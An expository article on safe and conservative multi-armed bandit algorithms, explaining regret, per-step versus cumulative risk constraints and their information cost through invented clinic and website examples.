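# What Per-Step Safety Rules Cost in Lost Information

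## Safety rules, learning and how the cost is measured

A per-step safety rule is a limit on risk that a decision-maker must respect in every decision, including the earliest ones, when it knows least. Such rules govern clinical trials, the tuning of machines and software that adjusts itself while in use. They protect whoever bears the outcome of each decision, but they also restrict what anyone can find out, because taking an action is often the only way to measure its risk. Researchers in decision theory and statistics study this conflict mainly through the bandit problem, a model in which "learning" and "cost" have exact meanings.

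In an invented example, a clinic has a well-understood treatment that cures 60 patients in 100 and seriously harms 5. A new treatment would cure 80, but the clinic has no data on it, and its harm rate might be 2 in 100 or 30 in 100. The clinic's rule is to give no treatment unless data show, with 95 percent confidence, that it harms at most 10 patients in 100. To pass, the new treatment would need at least 29 patients in a row without harm, because a treatment that harms exactly 10 in 100 has a slightly less than 5 percent chance of harming none of 29 patients. But the rule forbids giving it to even the first patient, so the clinic stays with the old treatment permanently. Its records are the same whether the new treatment is safe or dangerous, so it never learns which is true. The rule spares 25 patients in every 100 from serious harm if the new treatment is dangerous, but prevents 20 cures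 in every 100 if it is safe.

### The bandit problem and regret

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic bandit problem. A learner has K possible actions, called arms, and a fixed number of rounds, T. In each round it chooses one arm and receives a reward, which varies randomly around a mean the learner does not know. It sees only the chosen arm's reward. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. Medical trials, where each patient is a round and each treatment an arm, were a main motivation for the theory from its beginning in 1933.

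The standard measure of loss is regret, the gap between what the best arm would have earned on average and what the chosen arms earned on average:

R(T) = μ\* · T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ\* is the mean reward of the best arm, and μ(a_t) is the mean reward of the arm chosen in round t. If the new treatment is the best arm, a clinic that gives the old one to 1,000 patients has a regret of 800 − 600 = 200 cures.

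The rate at which regret grows matters most. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) count a learner as failing unless its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If regret equals the square root of the number of rounds, it reaches 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and keeps falling. The clinic's loss stays at 0.2 cures per patient, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of patients.

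In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) measure regret under a safety rule against the best action that truly meets the limit, whether or not the learner knows that it does. If the new treatment breaks the limit by harming 30 patients in 100, the old one is the best permitted action, and a clinic that uses it has no regret. Regret therefore counts only the rewards lost through ignorance, not those that even a fully informed decision-maker would have to give up to meet the limit.

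### Confidence bounds and the urge to explore

A learner that has tried an arm n times knows its average reward so far, and the true mean probably lies close by. For rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins uses a confidence radius of

r = √(2 log T / n)

with the natural logarithm. The average plus r is the upper confidence bound and the average minus r the lower one. For a fixed number of trials, the chance that the true mean lies outside them is at most 2/T⁴. With T = 10,000 the radius is 0.43 after 100 trials, 0.21 after 400 and 0.11 after 1,600. Halving the uncertainty takes four times the data.

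A learner with no safety rule can follow the UCB ("upper confidence bound") rule, which chooses the arm with the highest upper bound in each round. An arm's upper bound can be high because its average is high or because it has had few trials. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, trace the idea to a 1985 paper by Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins. Suppose that arm A has averaged 0.60 over 1,600 trials and arm B 0.40 over 100 trials. Their upper bounds are 0.71 and 0.83, so the rule picks B even though its average is lower. If B goes on averaging 0.40, its upper bound drops below A's after roughly another hundred trials, and the rule picks A again.

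To see why this works, suppose that every true mean lies within its bounds. The rule chose an arm because its upper bound was at least as high as the best arm's upper bound, which is at least as high as the best arm's true mean. The chosen arm's true mean is at most 2r below its upper bound, since 2r is the full width of its interval, so the loss in that round is at most 2r. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states this result as a lemma. Large losses can therefore come only from arms that have been tried few times, and each try narrows the arm's interval. With T = 10,000, an arm that is 0.2 worse than the best can be chosen at most about 1,840 times, for a total loss of about 370, whereas always choosing it would lose 2,000.

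### What a lower bound on regret means

Results about particular algorithms are upper bounds on how much those algorithms can lose. A lower bound applies to all algorithms, including those that nobody has invented. Slivkins proves the basic lower bound, which is that for any bandit algorithm there is some problem with K arms on which its expected regret over T rounds is at least of the order of √(KT). An algorithm can still do better on particular problems. For example, one that always picks the first arm has no regret when that arm is best, but it does have regret when another arm is better.

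The proof uses problems in which all arms have a mean of 0.5 except one, which is better by ε/2. Telling the better arm from the rest takes on the order of 1/ε² trials of each. With four arms and 10,000 rounds, an ε of 0.02 requires about 2,500 trials per arm, which uses all the rounds. A larger difference could be detected sooner, and with a smaller one each mistake would lose less reward. The UCB rule comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. A cruder plan that fixes all its tests in advance and then commits to the apparent winner has a guarantee of the order of T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the square root.

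A safe algorithm may do badly because it is poorly designed or because the safety rule makes a large loss unavoidable. A lower bound establishes the second explanation if it shows that every algorithm obeying the rule must do badly on some problem that is easier without the rule.

### Three kinds of rule

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven forms of safety limit for learners whose actions change the situation they face next. An important difference between safety rules is what they add up or average before comparing the result with the limit.

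A cumulative constraint applies to the running total, so earlier gains can offset later risks. Wu and colleagues study a company whose total revenue must always stay above a fixed share of what its usual strategy would have brought in. In the clinic, 100 patients on the old treatment produce 5 expected harms, where the limit would allow 10. The clinic could then give 25 more patients a treatment that harms 30 in 100, which would bring the expected total to 12.5 harms in 125 patients, exactly the limit.

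Per-step constraints don't allow such saving up, but they differ in what has to be safe within each round. Pacchiano and colleagues study a version that limits the expected risk of a randomised choice. The clinic may draw lots for each patient, giving the new treatment with probability one fifth, because the expected risk is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 in 100. Every patient faces that risk before the draw, but the one in five who are then assigned the new treatment face a risk of 30 in 100.

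The stricter version limits the risk of each action taken, with high probability in every round, so choosing treatments at random cannot make one that harms 30 in 100 patients acceptable. Pacchiano and colleagues consider this version overly conservative for many applications and offer the randomised one as a relaxation. The relaxation seems reasonable when the same party bears the outcome of every draw, as a company does when it tests how often its app should send notifications, but it is harder to defend to a patient who is assigned the riskier treatment.

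The table shows how much each rule lets the clinic use the new treatment, first if the clinic knows that the treatment harms 30 in 100 patients, and then if it knows nothing about the treatment and has to allow for the worst.

| What the rule limits | Harm rate known to be 30 in 100 | Harm rate could be anything up to 100 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Running total, after 100 patients on the old treatment | 25 patients in a row | 5 patients in a row |
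| Expected risk of each round's randomised choice | 1 patient in 5 | 1 patient in 19 |
| Risk of each action taken | None | None |

What a learner can find out depends on how the cost is measured, as listed in the right-hand column. If the limit applies to a running total or a lottery, the learner can try a completely unknown option a few times, and those trials narrow the option's bounds and allow more trials. If the limit applies to each action, the learner can't try the option at all, unless trials of permitted actions also provide information about the forbidden ones.

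*Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser rule, the "soft" constraint, which lets a learner break the limit as long as its total violations grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Safe rounds don't offset unsafe ones, so this differs from the clinic's running total. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which the cost that actually occurs in each round must stay under the limit with a chosen probability. The paper points out that an action whose average cost is within the limit can still have a disastrous result on a given day, especially when stronger actions also have more variable effects, as higher doses of a drug may.

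### Why learning needs a known safe start

The UCB rule favors arms whose rewards are uncertain, but a safety rule can exclude an action because its risk is uncertain. If the data allow any harm rate from 0 to 100 in 100, the upper bound on risk is 100 in 100, so a limit of 10 in 100 rules the action out. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, therefore keep one list of actions that are safe on at least one explanation compatible with the data and another of actions that are safe on every such explanation. The learner may choose only from the second list, called the certified safe set.

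Before the first round there are no data, so the learner cannot certify any action as safe without outside information. Sridharan and Yoo conclude that learning without violations is impossible unless the learner starts with some actions guaranteed to be safe, and Pacchiano and colleagues call a known safe action "absolutely necessary". According to *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026), assuming a known safe action was still standard practice in late 2026. This baseline action might be the current website, the lowest dose or the clinic's old treatment. A constraint on a running total also requires a baseline if it must hold from the first round, because the learner has not yet built up any surplus. Soft constraints do not require one, because they allow early violations.

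The rules that allow mixing leave room for exploration only when the baseline's risk is below the limit. The gap between the two is the safety margin, and a larger margin allows more exploration. If the old treatment harmed exactly 10 patients in 100, which is the limit, the clinic could neither save up an allowance nor give the new treatment any share in the lottery. With a baseline of 5 in 100, the lottery can give a wholly unknown treatment to one patient in 19; with a baseline of 9 in 100, it can do so for one in 91.

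A safe baseline can also be useless as a source of data. Dragazis and Pacchiano's algorithm does not need to be given a safe action, because in their model a dose of zero has no effect and so cannot be toxic. But rounds at zero give no information about the drug, and the algorithm leaves them out of its estimates. It can start learning because they also assume a known upper limit on the drug's toxicity per unit of dose, which guarantees that a range of small doses above zero is safe.

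### Harmless ignorance and dangerous uncertainty

Regret measures only the losses in the learner's own T rounds. That is adequate if nobody will ever use the untested option. In that case, the clinic may forgo some cures, which regret includes, but its ignorance of the new treatment's harm rate is harmless.

Suppose instead that a hospital outside the rule adopts the new treatment and gives it to 10,000 patients. If it harms 30 in 100, it harms 3,000 of them, which is 2,500 more than the old treatment would have harmed. A trial on 29 of the clinic's patients would have caused about 7 additional harms in expectation, with about a 1 in 31,000 chance of producing no harms and so missing the danger. Uncertainty about an untested option is dangerous when someone will face that option anyway. These figures don't settle whether the clinic should run the trial, since the 7 harms would fall on people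 the rule exists to protect, and the hospital might ignore the result. But a calculation that covers only the clinic's own patients leaves out the 2,500 additional harms at the hospital.

Each case therefore raises three questions: what does the rule forbid, what can be learned about the forbidden actions from the permitted ones, and what does the missing information cost and to whom? In the clinic's case, the rule forbids the new treatment, and using the old treatment provides no information about it. The cost depends on a harm rate the clinic cannot measure and on what the hospital does next.

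## A website that may not lose more than a tenth of its revenue

A limit on a running total lets a learner build up a surplus and then risk it on trials. Wu and colleagues work out what such a limit costs an invented company, Zonlex, which earns a little each time a visitor clicks on its landing page. Its engineers have refined the page for years, but the manager suspects that a different version would earn much more. Zonlex needs cash for daily operations, so its total revenue must never fall more than 10 percent below what the current page would have brought in. An ordinary bandit algorithm experiments most at the start, when it has the least data, so it could break this limit in its first few rounds.

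The company could instead run a standard A/B test, showing a new version to 10 percent of visitors. Even if the new version earned nothing, the loss would stay within the limit. But the manager would have to decide when to stop. Two versions with similar earnings take a long time to tell apart, and a test that ends too early may miss the better one.

### The exploration budget

In the model, which Wu and colleagues call a conservative bandit, the current page is the baseline. Its mean reward μ₀ is known from long use. There are also K alternatives, whose unknown means lie between 0 and 1. After every round t, the choices so far must satisfy

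μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

where α is the share of the baseline's revenue that the company is willing to risk, 0.1 for Zonlex. The rule concerns mean rewards, so an unlucky run of visitors does not count as a violation. The algorithm must satisfy it in all rounds at once with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent.

The exploration budget is the difference between the two sides. Each showing of the current page adds μ₀ − (1 − α)μ₀ = αμ₀ to it. Showing an alternative with mean μ adds μ − (1 − α)μ₀, which is negative only if the alternative earns less than 90 percent of what the current page does. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the same kind of percentage to each round separately, so no budget can accumulate.

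Suppose μ₀ is 0.5. Each round with the current page adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested page might have a mean of 0, so showing it once could reduce the budget by 0.45. Nine rounds with the current page add exactly that much, so the first trial can take place in round ten. The wait is 1/α − 1 rounds for any value of μ₀.

### Conservative UCB

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, Conservative UCB, adds a budget check to the UCB rule. In each round it takes four steps:

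1. It computes upper and lower confidence bounds for every alternative, replacing any negative lower bound with 0. For the current page, both bounds equal μ₀.
2. It picks the page with the highest upper bound, as the UCB rule would.
3. It works out the budget that would remain after showing this page, valuing every showing of an alternative, past or present, at that alternative's latest lower bound.
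4. If the result is zero or more, it shows the page. Otherwise it shows the current page.

Because the third step uses the latest bounds, old trials count for more as data accumulate. For example, a single alternative might have a true mean of 0.6 and an observed average that stays at 0.6. The simplest confidence radius in the paper is √(2 log(Ks³/δ)/s) after s trials, where δ is the permitted chance of error, here 0.05. The lower bound then stays at 0 for the first 92 trials, each of which requires nine more rounds with the current page. After that the lower bound rises, and the algorithm counts all the earlier trials at the higher value.

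The budget needed for the alternative peaks at about 73 after some 640 trials. From then on, each further trial raises the lower bound enough to allow the next one, so the algorithm never returns to the old page. By then it has shown the old page about 1,470 times, losing 0.1 each time, so its total regret is about 147. Without the rule, UCB would have had no regret here, because the better page's upper bound would have exceeded 0.5 in every round. The same calculation for stricter limits gives the following figures.

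| Share of revenue at risk (α) | Baseline rounds before the first trial | Baseline rounds in total | Reward lost in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | about 1,470 | about 147 |
| 0.01 | 99 | about 23,200 | about 2,320 |
| 0.001 | 999 | about 246,000 | about 24,600 |

### Saving for the next trial or for all of them

Wu and colleagues compare this algorithm with a plainer one, BudgetFirst, which shows only the current page until the budget could absorb the largest total loss that UCB might cause over the whole run, then switches permanently to UCB. That loss is of the order of √(KT). With four alternatives and a million rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the company would have to save 2,000 units of reward, which takes 40,000 rounds at 0.05 per round. If the current page is much worse than the best alternative, each of those rounds adds substantial regret, so BudgetFirst multiplies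 the regret of ordinary learning by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20.

Conservative UCB needs to save only enough for the next trial, and it can save again later. Its regret is of the order of

√(KT) + K/(αμ₀)

up to logarithmic factors. In the example this is 2,000 + 80, compared with 40,000 for BudgetFirst. The omitted factors matter for real cases. With one alternative, K/(αμ₀) is 20, whereas the regret in the worked example was 147. But the added term barely grows with the number of rounds, while BudgetFirst's waiting time grows with √T.

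A more detailed version of the bound depends on how good the pages are. Let Δ₀ be the gap between the current page and the best page, and Δᵢ the gap for alternative i. The main part of the added regret is then at most proportional to

(1/(αμ₀)) · [the sum over all alternatives of Δ₀ / max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ)]

If the current page is 0.01 below the best page and a poor alternative is 0.2 below the best, that alternative contributes 0.05 to the sum instead of 1 or more. The algorithm soon discards it. Showing the current page to build up enough revenue margin for the alternative's trials loses little, because the current page is nearly as good as the best.

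The algorithm can also estimate μ₀ as it goes, but it then has to allow for the current page earning more than it seems to, which raises the main constant in the bound from 6 to 7. Dropping the assumption of fixed means has a larger effect. If the alternatives' rewards can follow any sequence, including one chosen to mislead the learner, the added term in the guarantee becomes K/(αμ₀)² up to logarithms, or 1,600 in the example. Wu and colleagues left open whether that increase is unavoidable or comes from a weakness in their algorithm or proof.

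### Why every algorithm must pay

For rewards with fixed means, the added term is close to the best possible. Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm obeying the rule has, for some set of alternatives, an expected regret of at least

max{ K/(51.5 · αμ₀), √(KT)/7.2 }

provided that α is not too close to 1/T. The argument compares the budget with the cost of finding out which alternative is good. Take four alternatives, 10,000 rounds, μ₀ = 0.5 and a very strict α of 0.001. Over the whole run the company may fall short of the baseline's revenue by αμ₀T, which is 5 units.

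Suppose all four alternative pages have a mean of 0.3, so each trial loses 0.2 units. In each of four other situations, a different page has a mean of 0.7 and the other three stay at 0.3. An algorithm that reliably finds the good page when there is one has to try each page at least about six times, even when all four are bad. Those roughly 25 trials lose 5 units, which is the entire budget. An algorithm that stays within the rule when all the pages are bad therefore tests at least one page too little, and does badly if that page is the good one. The lower bound in this example is about 155, compared with 28 from the part of the bound that applies without the rule.

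With α = 0.1, the part due to the rule falls to about 1.6, while the ordinary part stays at 28. So for a company with many visitors and a 10 percent allowance, the unavoidable loss from the rule is small compared with the loss from learning. The two terms in the order of magnitude, K/(αμ₀) and √(KT), are equal after K/(αμ₀)² rounds, here 1,600.

The proof uses only the total at the end of the run, so it also covers a company that may run a deficit earlier, as long as it makes up the shortfall by the last round. Such a company can experiment sooner, but it may still lose no more than αμ₀T in total on bad pages. Allowing temporary deficits therefore does not improve the order of the regret in the worst case.

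The added regret becomes extreme when α shrinks as the run gets longer. If α = 1/T, the company must wait T − 1 rounds before its first trial, so it can try an untested page only in the last round, too late to use the result. Regret then grows in proportion to T. Wu and colleagues also consider limits of the form α = 1/Tᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, and find an added regret of up to the order of Tᵃ. Over a million rounds, an α of 0.001 corresponds to a = 1/2, where the added regret grows as fast as the ordinary regret from learning, and with a stricter limit it grows faster.

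### Simulations and less cautious tests

Wu and colleagues simulated a current page with a mean of 0.5, one better alternative at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. They averaged about 4,000 runs for each point on their graphs. In one experiment, they fixed the run at 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1. Conservative UCB had higher regret than unrestricted UCB, and the gap grew as α approached 0. In the other, they kept α at 0.1 and lengthened the run, and Conservative UCB's average loss per round eventually came close to UCB's. Knowing μ₀ in advance made relatively little difference.

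They also tested Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm that Lattimore (2015) introduced in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*. They tuned it to meet the revenue limit only by the last round. It had low regret but broke the limit in the early rounds. Being able to fall below the limit early and make up the loss later helped considerably in this example, although it does not improve the worst case.

Later simulations suggest that the limit itself causes little of the loss. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of a version of Conservative UCB that could check the budget against the true means but still had to learn which option was best. That version's regret was almost the same as unrestricted UCB's. The worked example above shows how this can happen. Each showing of the better page actually adds 0.15 to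 the budget, so the company never needed to build up the budget by showing the old page first. It spent 1,470 rounds on the old page only because it could not yet rule out that the new one was bad.

Garcelon and colleagues therefore looked for a better estimate of the budget. Conservative UCB calculates the budget as if every alternative were as bad as its lower bound allows, all at once. Their test starts from the total reward that the alternatives have actually produced and subtracts a single allowance for luck. This is often smaller than the separate allowances combined, because chance errors partly cancel in a total. When the most promising option fails the test, their algorithm takes the most promising option that passes instead of immediately returning to the baseline.

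They tested this on 70 randomly generated problems, each with ten options, a million rounds and α = 0.05. Even in the problem where their method had the smallest advantage, it cut regret by more than 51 percent. The new estimate alone cut it by 43 percent and the new choice of option alone by 12 percent. The order of their regret guarantee did not improve, so the evidence for the gain is mainly experimental. They also studied a manager who checks revenue only at fixed intervals. If the checks are far enough apart, the added regret disappears from the guarantee.

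Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, changed the rule to cover the reward actually received, with no permitted chance of failure. This stronger guarantee suits a start-up that has to make a debt payment even if it is unlucky. It is also easier to check, because the company knows exactly how much it has received. Their algorithm tries an alternative whenever the money already received would satisfy the rule even if the trial earned nothing.

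With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, the first trial still comes in round ten. But if the visitor clicks, the budget immediately rises by 0.55, which is enough for another trial. For a single alternative that 60 percent of visitors click on, the algorithm needs only about 20 baseline rounds on average. Conservative UCB needed 1,470 in the earlier example, partly because its confidence radius allows for noisier rewards than clicks. Du and colleagues also show that the regret added by their rule does not grow with T. However, they assume that at least one alternative beats the baseline, so their algorithm never has to identify the old page as the best. If the old page were the best, the algorithm would keep spending its budget on worse pages.

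*SHPRR* (2026) combines a limit on actual losses with a harder setting where the learner can't use the baseline at all. After every trial, the learner's total shortfall from the baseline's known average must be within a fixed allowance, which only rewards above that average can refill. The learner aims to gain information about the options within this allowance and a fixed number of trials, so it can't first build up a reserve by playing safe.

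### Learning about many options at once

In the basic model, a trial of one page provides no information about the others. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each option by d features and assumes that its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. For a website, the features might be the length of the headline and the number of images. The weights are unknown but the same for all options, so every trial helps to predict the reward of every option that shares its features. Before choosing a promising option, the paper's algorithm checks that the revenue rule would hold under the worst weights compatible with the data.

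The algorithm provably returns to the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs. This is because the shortfall caused by exploration grows roughly with the square root of the number of exploratory rounds, while the allowance grows in proportion to that number. The allowance eventually exceeds the shortfall and remains larger. The rule therefore adds a fixed amount to the regret. This amount is larger when α is small and smaller when the baseline is nearly optimal.

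The simulations used 100 options and four features, with the tenth-best option as the baseline. The conservative algorithm used only the baseline at first, and did so for longer when α was smaller. Afterwards, its average loss approached that of the unrestricted version. In the first 1,000 rounds, the unrestricted version broke the rule a significant number of times, while the conservative version never did.

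### Why the cost is a price of information

Zonlex has to save up for trials because it can't see how a visitor would have reacted to a page it did not show. An investor who holds an index fund, by contrast, can look up what every other asset earned on the same day, and so can study the alternatives without buying them. Researchers call this full information, as opposed to the bandit feedback that Zonlex receives.

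The difference matters most under a stricter promise than a percentage of revenue, namely that the expected loss against the baseline never exceeds a fixed amount B. With full information, keeping this promise adds almost nothing to the learner's overall loss. Suppose there is one alternative, which is either better or worse than the baseline by ε per round. The learner can stay with the baseline and watch the alternative until the evidence is strong, which takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the alternative is better, the learner loses ε in each of these rounds, or about 1/ε in total. If ε is so small that the wait would outlast the run, the learner loses at most εT. In both cases the loss is at most on the order of √T, which is the usual loss from learning, and the learner rarely switches to a worse alternative.

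Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, give a full-information algorithm that achieves this kind of result for many options. Its loss against the baseline is at most on the order of (log T)², and its regret against the best option is on the order of √T up to logarithmic factors, even when rewards do not follow fixed averages. In that case, they assume the environment reacts only to a limited degree to the learner's past actions.

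With bandit feedback, the learner must give up the baseline's reward each time it observes the alternative. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), by the same three researchers, proves how much difference this makes. Its example has a baseline with a constant reward and one alternative that is better or worse by ε. Suppose the learner promises to lose at most 10 units against the baseline, and ε is 1/220. If the alternative is worse, each trial loses 1/220 of a unit, so the learner can try it about 2,200 times on average. The average of 2,200 yes-or-no outcomes has a typical error of about 0.011, but the good and bad versions of the alternative differ by only 0.009, so 2,200 trials can't reliably separate them.

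A learner that meets its guarantee when the alternative is bad will therefore often underuse the alternative when it is good. Its expected regret over T rounds is then at least T/(330B). With B = 10 and 100 million rounds, this lower bound is about 30,000, or three times the square root of T, and it doubles when T doubles.

Lattimore had found the general form of this trade-off in 2015, and called the results "elegant, but disappointing". With K options and T rounds, if an algorithm guarantees a regret of at most B against one chosen option, its worst-case regret against some other option is at least on the order of KT/B. Leaving out constants, a learner with two options and a million rounds can guarantee a regret of about 1,000 against each. Lowering the guarantee against the baseline to 100 raises the worst-case regret against the alternative to roughly 10,000. If the baseline guarantee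 stays constant as T grows, the worst-case regret against the alternative grows in proportion to T.

The trade-off also explains why Zonlex can follow its rule and still run the experiments it needs. A percentage limit permits a total loss of B = αμ₀T, which increases with every round. Substituting this into KT/B gives K/(αμ₀), the same quantity as in the lower bound of Wu and colleagues. Over a million rounds, Zonlex may fall 50,000 units behind the baseline, far more than its experiments require. A company with the same website and alternatives that promised its shareholders never to fall more than 50 units behind might never find out which page is best.

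### Baselines that provide information

The impossibility result assumes a baseline that always takes the same action. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result need not hold if the baseline is randomised. If the baseline takes every action with probability at least δ, a learner can keep its expected loss against the baseline to at most 1 unit and still have a regret of about √T/δ against the best action, ignoring logarithmic factors. Examples of such baselines are playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability (δ = 1/3) and a website's existing policy of showing each of four pages to a quarter of its visitors (δ = 1/4).

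Müller and colleagues' algorithm mostly follows the baseline at first and gives a small share of the decisions to a learning algorithm. To compare actions that it takes with different frequencies, it divides each observed loss by the probability with which it chose that action. When these estimates show that the baseline is doing badly, it doubles the learner's share and starts a new phase. The advantage gained over the baseline in one phase offsets the greater risk in the next. They also prove that regret must increase as δ gets smaller, at least in proportion to √(T/δ) in long runs, because a baseline that almost never takes some action provides little information about it.

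In *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, Hu and colleagues extend this to choices with several parts, such as a route made up of roads. The learner sees the loss from each part it uses, so the baseline has to include every part some of the time, but not every combination. If the baseline sometimes uses parts 1 and 2 and sometimes parts 2 and 3, the learner can work out the loss from using 1 and 3 together, even though the baseline never combines them. The learner's total loss relative to the baseline grows only with the logarithm of T. This guarantee is for the average over possible runs, so a company could still fall further behind in a single run. The rule of Wu and colleagues, by contrast, has to hold throughout a run with high probability.

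*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies a case in which falling back on the baseline could stop learning altogether. The system shows a user two items, such as recommendations or answers from a language model, and records only which one the user prefers. Showing the baseline item twice would be safe, but the user's preference would then be a coin flip and provide no information. The algorithm instead pairs the baseline with the item whose comparison would be most informative. This is allowed because the paper's revenue-like limit counts only the better item in each pair, so any pair that contains the baseline is acceptable.

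With this change, the regret the limit adds again stops growing with the number of rounds when the items' values depend linearly on known features. Deb and colleagues also found that Kazerouni and colleagues' budget test can fail here if used unchanged. Comparisons show the differences between items but not their absolute values, so a lower bound on total value may never tighten, and regret can grow in proportion to T. Deb and colleagues' own test measures each item by its chance of beating the best one available, which depends only on differences. The protection is weaker than Zonlex's in one respect, because the user still sees the second item and the limit doesn't restrict how bad that item may be.

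## Options whose risk must stay under a limit in every round

Zonlex could pay for risky trials with revenue it had already earned, but a limit on each round rules that out. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, study how well a learner can do under such a limit. Each of K options has an unknown average reward and an unknown average cost, both between 0 and 1, and the learner observes a noisy value of each when it takes the option. In every round, the learner chooses the probability of taking each option, and the resulting expected cost may not exceed a limit τ. The learner knows from the start that one particular option has an average cost below τ.

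Even a learner that knew all the averages might do best with a lottery between an option whose risk is above the limit and one whose risk is below it. With a single limit, the best lottery never needs more than two options.

### How a small margin slows learning

Suppose the safe option costs 0.1 and the limit is 0.2. The learner has no data on a second option, so it has to presume a cost of 1. If it takes that option with probability p, the presumed cost of the lottery is 0.1 · (1 − p) + p, which stays within the limit as long as p is at most

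(0.2 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

With a limit of 0.11, the highest permitted probability of choosing the second option is 0.01/0.9, or 1/90. The first trial of that option therefore takes 9 rounds on average under the looser limit and 90 under the tighter one. The other rounds use the safe option and provide no information about the second.

Each trial of the second option narrows the confidence bounds on its risk, and as the upper bound falls, the learner may choose the option more often. With a confidence radius of √(2 log T / n) after n trials and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the first 100 trials take about 750 rounds at a risk limit of 0.2 and 7,500 at a limit of 0.11. Once the upper bound falls to the limit, the learner may choose the second option every time.

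If the second option's true risk is 0.1, the same as the safe option's, the radius has to shrink to the size of the safety margin. With a margin of 0.1, that takes about 2,760 trials, collected over about 5,200 rounds. With a margin of 0.01, it takes about 276,000 trials over about 550,000 rounds. The wait is about a hundred times as long mainly because the learner has to know the risk ten times as precisely.

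An option whose true risk equals the limit is even harder to handle, because the upper bound on its risk always stays a little above the limit and the learner can never stop giving some rounds to the safe option. The table shows how many of a million rounds go to the safe option if the learner always gives the second option the largest permitted share.

| True cost of the second option | Limit 0.2 (margin 0.1) | Limit 0.11 (margin 0.01) |
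|---|---|---|
| 0.1, the same as the safe option | about 2,500 | about 273,000 |
| Exactly the limit | about 99,000 | about 633,000 |

If the second option earns 0.2 more per round, the total loss ranges from about 500 units to about 127,000. All of this loss comes from uncertainty about risk, since the example assumes the learner already knows which option earns more.

The example also assumes that the learner knows the margin. Pacchiano and colleagues consider a learner that knows its first option is safe but not its exact risk. It must start by taking only that option until it has a rough estimate of the margin. They calculate that this takes at least 16 · log T / margin² rounds in a run of T rounds. In a run of a million rounds, that is about 22,000 rounds if the margin is 0.1. If the margin is 0.01, it is about 2.2 million, which is longer than the whole run.

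### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

Pacchiano and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses an upper confidence bound for each option's reward and another for its risk. In each round, it finds the lottery with the highest presumed reward among those whose presumed risk is within the limit.

A learner's pessimism about an untried option's risk can cancel out its optimism about the option's reward. Suppose the limit on expected risk is 0.2, the safe option has a risk of 0.1 and earns nothing, and a familiar option has a risk of 0.2 and earns 0.5. A new option would earn 1 with a risk of only 0.1, but the learner has no data on it and presumes that both its reward and its risk are 1. The familiar option is already at the limit, so to give the new option a probability of 1%, the learner would have to lower the familiar option's probability by 9 percentage points and raise the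 safe option's by 8. That would lose 0.045 in expected reward from the familiar option and gain at most 0.01 from the new one, so the learner doesn't try the new option.

The learner therefore keeps taking the familiar option, which provides no information about the new one, and loses 0.5 in every round. This is incomplete learning, in which a learner settles permanently on a worse option because that option produces no data that would reveal the mistake. The learner would consider the new option worth trying only if it valued that option at more than 4.5, but no reward can exceed 1.

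Pacchiano and colleagues solve this by increasing optimism about rewards: they multiply the confidence radius for rewards by 1 + 2/margin and leave the radius for costs unchanged. The multiplier is 21 for a margin of 0.1 and 201 for a margin of 0.01.

Its size follows from comparing the learner's choice with the best lottery. That lottery truly meets the limit, but the learner's upper bounds may put its cost above τ. Blending it with the safe option brings the presumed cost back down. If the average confidence radius of the options in the lottery is β, the blend can keep at least a share margin/(margin + 2β) of the best lottery. The enlarged optimism has to make up for the reward lost in blending, so the multiplier α must satisfy

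[margin / (margin + 2β)] · [r\* + (α − 1)β] ≥ r\*

where r\* is the best lottery's true reward. Since r\* is at most 1, a multiplier of 1 + 2/margin is enough. The radius β cancels out, so the same multiplier works throughout the run.

The disadvantage is that the learner goes on trying poor options for longer. Its regret guarantee grows by the same factor and is of the order of

√(KT) / margin

up to logarithms. For four options and a million rounds, leaving out constants, that is 20,000 with a margin of 0.1 and 200,000 with a margin of 0.01, compared with 2,000 for ordinary learning. Zonlex's limit on a running total only added a term to the ordinary regret, whereas here the guarantee multiplies the whole of it.

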